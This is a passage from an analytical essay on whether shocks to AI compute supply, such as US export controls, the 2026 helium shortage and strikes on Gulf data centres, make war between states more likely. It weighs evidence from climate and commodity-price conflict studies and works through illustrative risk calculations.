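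Other analysts expect shortages to slow China down or make it more inventive. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that export controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research on Chinese firms' responses, which include evading the controls, redesigning products to avoid American parts, and getting more out of the chips they have. According to one work it cites, controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress.

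This research is indirect evidence against the warnings, because a country that can find substitutes has less reason to fight over what it has lost. But these analysts mostly ask whether controls work, so their not predicting war is weak evidence of whether they think it likely. The think tank CNAS (2026) comes closer to a view on this. It recommends both denying American technology to China's AI developers and opening diplomatic channels with China about AI, so it evidently thinks diplomacy would still be possible if the technology were denied.

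### What states did when they lost chips

Several countries have already lost access to chips or computing power. None of their governments went to war over it, though all the losses were partial.

| Shock | Cause | Size | Who was hurt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei ban, 2020 | US export rules | One company's access to advanced chips and design tools | Huawei | Huawei developed its own AI chips |
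| Chip shortage, 2020–2022 | Pandemic and surging demand | Worldwide, mostly ordinary chips | Carmakers and other manufacturers in many countries | Subsidies for domestic plants and a search for new suppliers |
| Export controls, from October 2022 | US policy towards China | Advanced chips, chipmaking machinery and technical help | Chinese AI developers and chipmakers | Investment in self-sufficiency, workarounds, and controls on rare-earth exports |
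| Remote-access rule, from 19 November 2026 | US policy towards China | Remote use of advanced chips | Chinese developers who rent computing power | Not yet clear |

The 2020–2022 shortage is the only one of the four that no government imposed. The United States later set aside more than $50 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act to build advanced chip plants at home.

The controls of October 2022 covered chips and the machinery and human assistance needed to make them, as Collins and Erickson (2023) explain in *Silicon Hegemon*. The United States tightened the controls a year later. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they gave officials no way to check where chips ended up after a sale, or to stop Chinese companies from renting equivalent computing power through cloud services.

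China still has only about 15% of the world's high-end AI computing power, compared with 74% for the United States, according to figures that Pham and Scholten cite. The Federal Reserve has described the data as uncertain, but Pham and Scholten doubt that measurement error explains the whole gap. China would probably have had less than the United States even without the controls, so the gap does not measure the shock. China made self-sufficiency in advanced chips and AI a central aim of its latest five-year plan. It also restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, and in 2025 extended those restrictions beyond its borders.

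The United States meanwhile loosened some of its export rules. It lifted restrictions on chip-design software in July 2025, and in January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. It later approved sales of the chip to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. China has therefore never faced the complete and lasting loss that the comparison with Japan's oil depends on.

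*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that proposed US rules had also sought to restrict cloud services that give Chinese companies equivalent computing power. A US rule on remote access to chips has been in force since 19 November 2026, so it is too early to tell how China will respond.

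## What carries over from climate to compute

Anyone who uses the climate studies to forecast the effects of a compute shock is arguing by analogy, because the studies can't be repeated with chips in place of rain. The analogy is weakest on causation. An army can't start a drought, but conflict can cause a compute shock, since armies can destroy data centres and governments deliberately cut off one another's chips.

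### War can cause the shortage

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in late February 2026 and caused a compute shock almost at once. Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and forced them offline. Banking and payment services had outages, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

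The war also threatened the supply of new chips. Chipmakers need helium, a by-product of liquefied natural gas, and Qatar produces about a third of the world's supply. On 2 March Iran attacked Ras Laffan, a centre of Qatar's gas industry, and Qatar then suspended its liquefied gas exports. The National's *Iran war puts endangered helium supplies at risk as Qatar halts exports* (2026) quoted an estimate that other sources could replace only about half of the lost helium. Taiwan was especially exposed. Jingyue Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026) reports that Taiwanese chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

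In a data set with one row per country per year, the Gulf states would have both a loss of compute and a war in 2026. An analyst could easily mistake this for evidence that losing compute leads to war. In this case, monthly data would show that the war came first.

But the order of events doesn't always show which one caused the other. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, repeats a warning by the economists Deaton and Miller that political events often cause economic changes that come before them. A government that expects a war may stop selling chips to its enemy a year in advance. The embargo would then come before the war in the data, even though the expectation of war caused it.

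Measures of dependence can mislead in a similar way, because conflict can change them. Suppose a country exports oil worth 20 and the rest of its economy is worth 80, so oil is 20% of the total. If fighting shrinks the rest to 60, oil's share rises to 25% even though the country exports no more of it. *Natural Resources and Conflict* cites work by Brunnschweiler and Bulte, who found that the link between resources and conflict disappeared when they measured the stock of resources instead of dependence on them. Dependence on foreign chips could also change before a war if a government prepares by building its own chip plants.

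With embargoes, hostility can cause both the shortage and the war. In an invented set of 10,000 yearly observations of pairs of states, 1,000 are of hostile pairs, with a 5% chance of war, and 9,000 are of friendly pairs, with a 0.1% chance. Hostile pairs have a chip embargo half the time, and friendly pairs have one 1% of the time. The embargoes themselves have no effect on war.

| | Observations | Expected wars | Risk of war |
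|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | 590 | 25.1 | 4.3% |
| No embargo | 9,410 | 33.9 | 0.36% |

War is nearly 12 times as common under an embargo, although no embargo caused a war. Adding a constant for each pair of states would account for permanent hostility between them, but not for hostility that rises and falls. Governments tend to impose controls when hostility rises.

The bias can also make embargoes look less dangerous than they are. If governments avoid embargoes that they think would provoke an attack, the embargoes on record will be the safer ones.

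### Compute shocks that nobody chose

An earthquake under a cluster of chip plants, or a fire in one of them, would be much more like a drought. So would a shortage caused by someone else's war. Japan and South Korea lost Qatari helium for reasons that had nothing to do with their relations, so a researcher could fairly ask whether the loss made them more hostile to each other. The same question would be harder to answer for the United States and China, because the United States was fighting in the war that caused the shortage.

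Importers mostly responded by finding other suppliers and protecting their own stocks. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reported that by July the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to buyers in all three. In June, *China moves to build helium reserve* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Japan's largest industrial gas supplier would raise its helium prices by more than 30% on average.

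China temporarily banned helium exports in July. An economist quoted in ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* (2026) thought China was more likely trying to secure supplies for its own industry than to pressure anyone.

These responses are encouraging, but the test was mild. Although the shortage has lasted, paying more for American helium is a much smaller problem than having no chips. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) forecast no immediate threat to chip production. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) reported that the shortage was continuing in October, and in November Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) put the loss at about 30% of the world's supply.

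The helium shortage was also only one of several. *El Niño Will Supercharge Shocks Like the Iran War* (Ellison, 2026) describes the largest oil shock since the Second World War and disrupted supplies of gas and fertiliser, and warns that El Niño could make food shortages worse. If two helium importers get into a dispute in 2027, a researcher will struggle to tell which shortage caused it, or whether any did.

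An earthquake in Taiwan would be a flawed test for the same reason. It could wreck chip plants, but it could also damage ports and airfields and so make the island easier to attack. An invasion that followed might have little to do with chips. A fire in a single plant would be a cleaner test, but probably too small a shock to reveal much.

A government might also refuse to believe that a fire was an accident. Few people blame a drought on a foreign power, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to secretly sabotage one another's AI projects. An accidental shock could therefore lead to retaliation if the victim suspected a rival.

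### Poor farmers and worried governments

The climate evidence mostly concerns poor people who lose income. Burke and colleagues sort the ways weather can lead to violence into five categories: economic conditions, socio-demographics, migration and transport, politics and institutions, and psychology and physiology. Many of the warnings about compute centre on a government's fear that a rival state will overtake it, which is not one of the five.

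A farmhand who joins an armed group replaces the wage he has lost, but a government that goes to war over chips may not get any chips, and it risks the rest of its economy. This weakens one defense of the comparison, that a government, like the farmhand, has less to lose by fighting after a shock.

Another difference makes a compute shock look more dangerous than a drought. Rain usually returns the next year, but a government that goes without new chips for two years may fear that it will never catch up. That fear would give it a reason to act quickly that a farmer waiting for rain doesn't have.

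Burke and colleagues suggest that insurance for herders could weaken the link between weather and violence, as cash transfers have done. A country's equivalent might be a stockpile of chips, or a promise by other states to share computing power after an accident. Between rivals, however, such protection could make war more likely. On Pham and Scholten's reasoning, a government with a large stockpile has less to lose by starting a war.

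Bargaining theory gives a reason to doubt that a visible loss would lead to war. Morgan and Reinhardt (2014), in *Commodity Price Volatility and Civil Conflict*, argue that when both sides can see that one has an advantage, the stronger side gets more concessions but fighting does not increase.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. War would cost each of them 10, and each has an even chance of winning, so the first state will accept any share above 40. A compute shock then cuts its chance of winning to 25%. If both states know this, the first will accept anything above 15 and the second will offer up to 35, so they can still reach a deal. But if the first state believes its chances are still even, it will hold out for 40, which is more than the second will offer.

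Both sides in a dispute can usually see how much rain has fallen, but they can't easily see how many chips a rival has stockpiled, smuggled or rented abroad. Nobody knows how much losing a given amount of compute would weaken an army, either. A compute shock could be more dangerous than a drought because the two sides disagree about its effects. The climate studies don't test whether this kind of uncertainty makes war more likely.

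### Are commodity prices a nearer guide?

Studies of commodity prices may be more relevant than studies of rain, because they examine sudden gains and losses that reach a country through trade. A typical study tests whether fighting in coffee-growing districts changes with the world price of coffee.

*Commodity Price Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi 2014) states the method's assumptions: local fighting must not affect the world price, each place's exposure to that price must be fixed in advance, and the exposure must be large enough to influence behaviour. Chips may well meet the last condition. But the United States and China are so large that their disputes affect the chip market, and both are trying to change their exposure.

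Bazzi also lists four ways a higher price could affect fighting. Higher wages and government revenue should reduce it, but a higher price can also make control of the state more valuable or help rebels pay for a war. Theory therefore doesn't predict whether a price rise will increase or reduce conflict.

The evidence is divided too. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) studied price shocks for 65 commodities between 1957 and 2007 and found no effect on the outbreak of conflicts, even for large shocks in high-risk countries. Rising prices were weakly linked to shorter and less deadly wars. In an earlier version (2011), they argued that errors and publication bias had probably distorted research on the subject. Bazzi nevertheless ended his summary of their results by cautioning that a failure to find an effect does not prove there is none.

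*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) found 46 natural experiments on the question, 37 of which had estimates that could be pooled, 88 in all. All concern armed conflict within countries. The effects below are in standard deviations of conflict per standard deviation of price, so they aren't comparable with the percentages in the climate studies. The last column gives the average from a model that allows the true effect to differ between settings.

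| Commodity | Estimates | Average in these studies | Average if effects differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 88 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021* | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | 0.010* | 0.010* |
| Minerals from small-scale mining | 16 | 0.004* | 0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mining | 4 | −0.000 | 0.003 |
| Several types together | 10 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

\* Significant at the 5% level.

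Such small averages can represent large changes in the number of attacks. When Blair and colleagues applied their averages to two South American cases, a 191% rise in coffee prices corresponded to 55% fewer attacks, and a 116% rise in oil prices corresponded to 16% more attacks by paramilitaries.

The result for farm products fits the farmhand story, but it is a poor basis for predicting effects elsewhere. When the model lets effects differ between settings, the average effect is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.165). The estimated spread of effects across settings is about 0.033, which implies that higher farm prices would increase conflict in roughly two settings out of five. The countries in these studies were also, on average, 40% as wealthy as the world at large and two-thirds more prone to conflict.

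Ciccone, who had challenged the early rainfall results, reanalysed Bazzi and Blattman's data in 2025. Their price index had weighted each commodity by its recent share of a country's exports. Political trouble can change those shares, so the index may have reflected more than world prices. When Ciccone held the shares fixed, a rise of one standard deviation in farm prices over three years reduced the chance of a new civil war by about 30%. With shifting shares, the estimated effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

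The weights may not explain the whole disagreement, because Bazzi had reported that the null result held with fixed shares from 1980. The two analyses also grouped commodities differently, and Bazzi and Blattman adjusted each shock for the importance of exports to the economy. A study of compute would need the same care about measurement, because the number of chips a country buys depends on its own government's plans as well as on what others will sell to it.

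Even if Ciccone is right, a fall in farm prices hurts sellers, while a compute shock would mainly hurt buyers, so people who buy food are a better comparison. The International Growth Centre's *Food fights* reports that when world food prices rise, large-scale conflict decreases in Africa's farming areas but increases in its cities. This may be the best evidence for the analogy, since it suggests that violence can increase when people have to pay more for something vital. But this violence is within countries, and a hungry household has fewer alternatives than a government short of chips.

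Chip plants might also be worth seizing, as oil fields are. A shortage makes the surviving plants more valuable, and the result for oil suggests that this would lead to more fighting. Commercial mines are probably a closer match, because they also need engineers and equipment that an attacker may lack. Blair and colleagues found no effect for these mines, and suggest that realistic price rises don't lead to fighting when production is too difficult to take over. There are only four estimates, so this explanation is no more than a reasonable guess.

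### From a percentage to a risk of war

Suppose, for illustration, that two rival states have a 1% chance of going to war in a given year. The best-known climate figure, 14% more conflict per 1σ, would raise that to 1.14%. Four 1σ steps would raise it to about 1.7% (1% × 1.14⁴). With the later estimates of 2.5% to 5% per 1σ, four steps would raise it only to between 1.1% and 1.2%.

Someone who says that a compute shock "would cause war" presumably means that war would be at least as likely as not. Starting from 1%, that requires a risk ratio of 50 or more. At 14% a step it would take about 30 steps, which is far outside anything the climate studies cover. The ratio needed is smaller when war is already likely:

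| Yearly risk before the shock | After one step of 14% | After four steps | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.34% | 250 |
| 1% | 1.14% | 1.7% | 50 |
| 5% | 5.7% | 8.4% | 10 |
| 30% | 34% | 51% | 1.7 |

The bottom row is the case most favorable to the warnings. In a severe crisis, a shock with a moderate effect could make war more likely than not. But the crisis would account for 30 of the 51 percentage points, so naming the shock as the cause would be misleading.

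A small increase in the risk of war can still be worth preventing. If a war would kill 10 million people, raising its probability from 1% to 1.14% for one year adds 14,000 expected deaths. That is a good reason to avoid compute shocks, even if war would remain very unlikely after one.

All these calculations measure shocks in standard deviations (σ), and compute has no established σ. Decades of weather records show how far a typical year in a given place departs from normal. Computing power has no normal level, because countries keep adding to it, and the shocks that people worry about most, such as a blockade of Taiwan, have not happened. An analyst would have to make up a value for σ, and the result would depend on that value.

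Suppose a country's computing power usually doubles every year, but a shock halves it instead. The country then has a quarter of what its government expected. If a typical year departs from the trend by about 10%, the shortfall is about 14σ on a logarithmic scale, and the calculation gives a risk of war of about 6%. If the typical departure is about 30%, the shortfall is less than 5σ, and the risk is 1.8%. Neither figure is a forecast, because nobody has shown that the 14% applies to chips.

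### What a peaceful record can rule out

Another way to estimate the risk is to count past shocks. The four listed in the previous section, together with the loss of helium and the strikes on the Gulf data centres, make six. Suppose an analyst decides that none of the six started a new war. If each had the same chance, p, of doing so, and they were independent, the chance of six peaceful outcomes was (1 − p)⁶. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

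p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

The record is compatible with any risk of war from zero to 39% per shock. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 shocks without a war.

The record of six shocks without a war is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. If each shock had a 50% chance of starting a war, all six would pass peacefully only 1.6% of the time. If the chance were 10%, all six would pass peacefully 53% of the time, so the record doesn't rule out a risk of that size.

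Even the 39% limit assumes that the six cases are independent and comparable, which they are not. Three of them are American restrictions aimed at China or a Chinese company, so a single Chinese decision to be patient could explain why none of the three led to war. If the six cases contain only as much information as three independent ones, the limit rises to 63%. The newest restriction is too recent to provide much evidence. The data centre strikes happened during a war, and none of the six shocks deprived a major power of most of its chips.

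People who take the warnings seriously can fairly reply that a weak link between weather and violence doesn't show that a compute shock is safe. If a government's fear of falling behind works differently from a farmer's loss of income, a compute shock could have a far larger effect than any drought.

Compute differs from drought, but that alone is no reason to think a compute shock would have a larger effect on conflict. Someone who sets aside the small effects of drought because compute is different can't then cite the same research as evidence that scarcity leads to war. The argument that a compute shock would cause war has to rest on evidence about governments, such as what leaders planned when they lost a vital supply, and that evidence has to include cases that ended peacefully as well as those that ended in war.

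### Questions to ask about such a claim

1. How likely was war before the shock, how likely would it be afterwards, and over what period?
2. Did someone choose to cause the loss, and were the two sides already close to war?
3. Did the rival lose compute too, or did the shock hit only one side?
4. Who would decide to fight, and would winning restore the supply?
5. How long does the government expect the loss to last, and what could it do instead of fighting?
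6. Does the evidence concern riots, civil wars, disputes between states or full-scale wars between them?
7. How many similar losses passed without a war, and did the person making the claim look for them?
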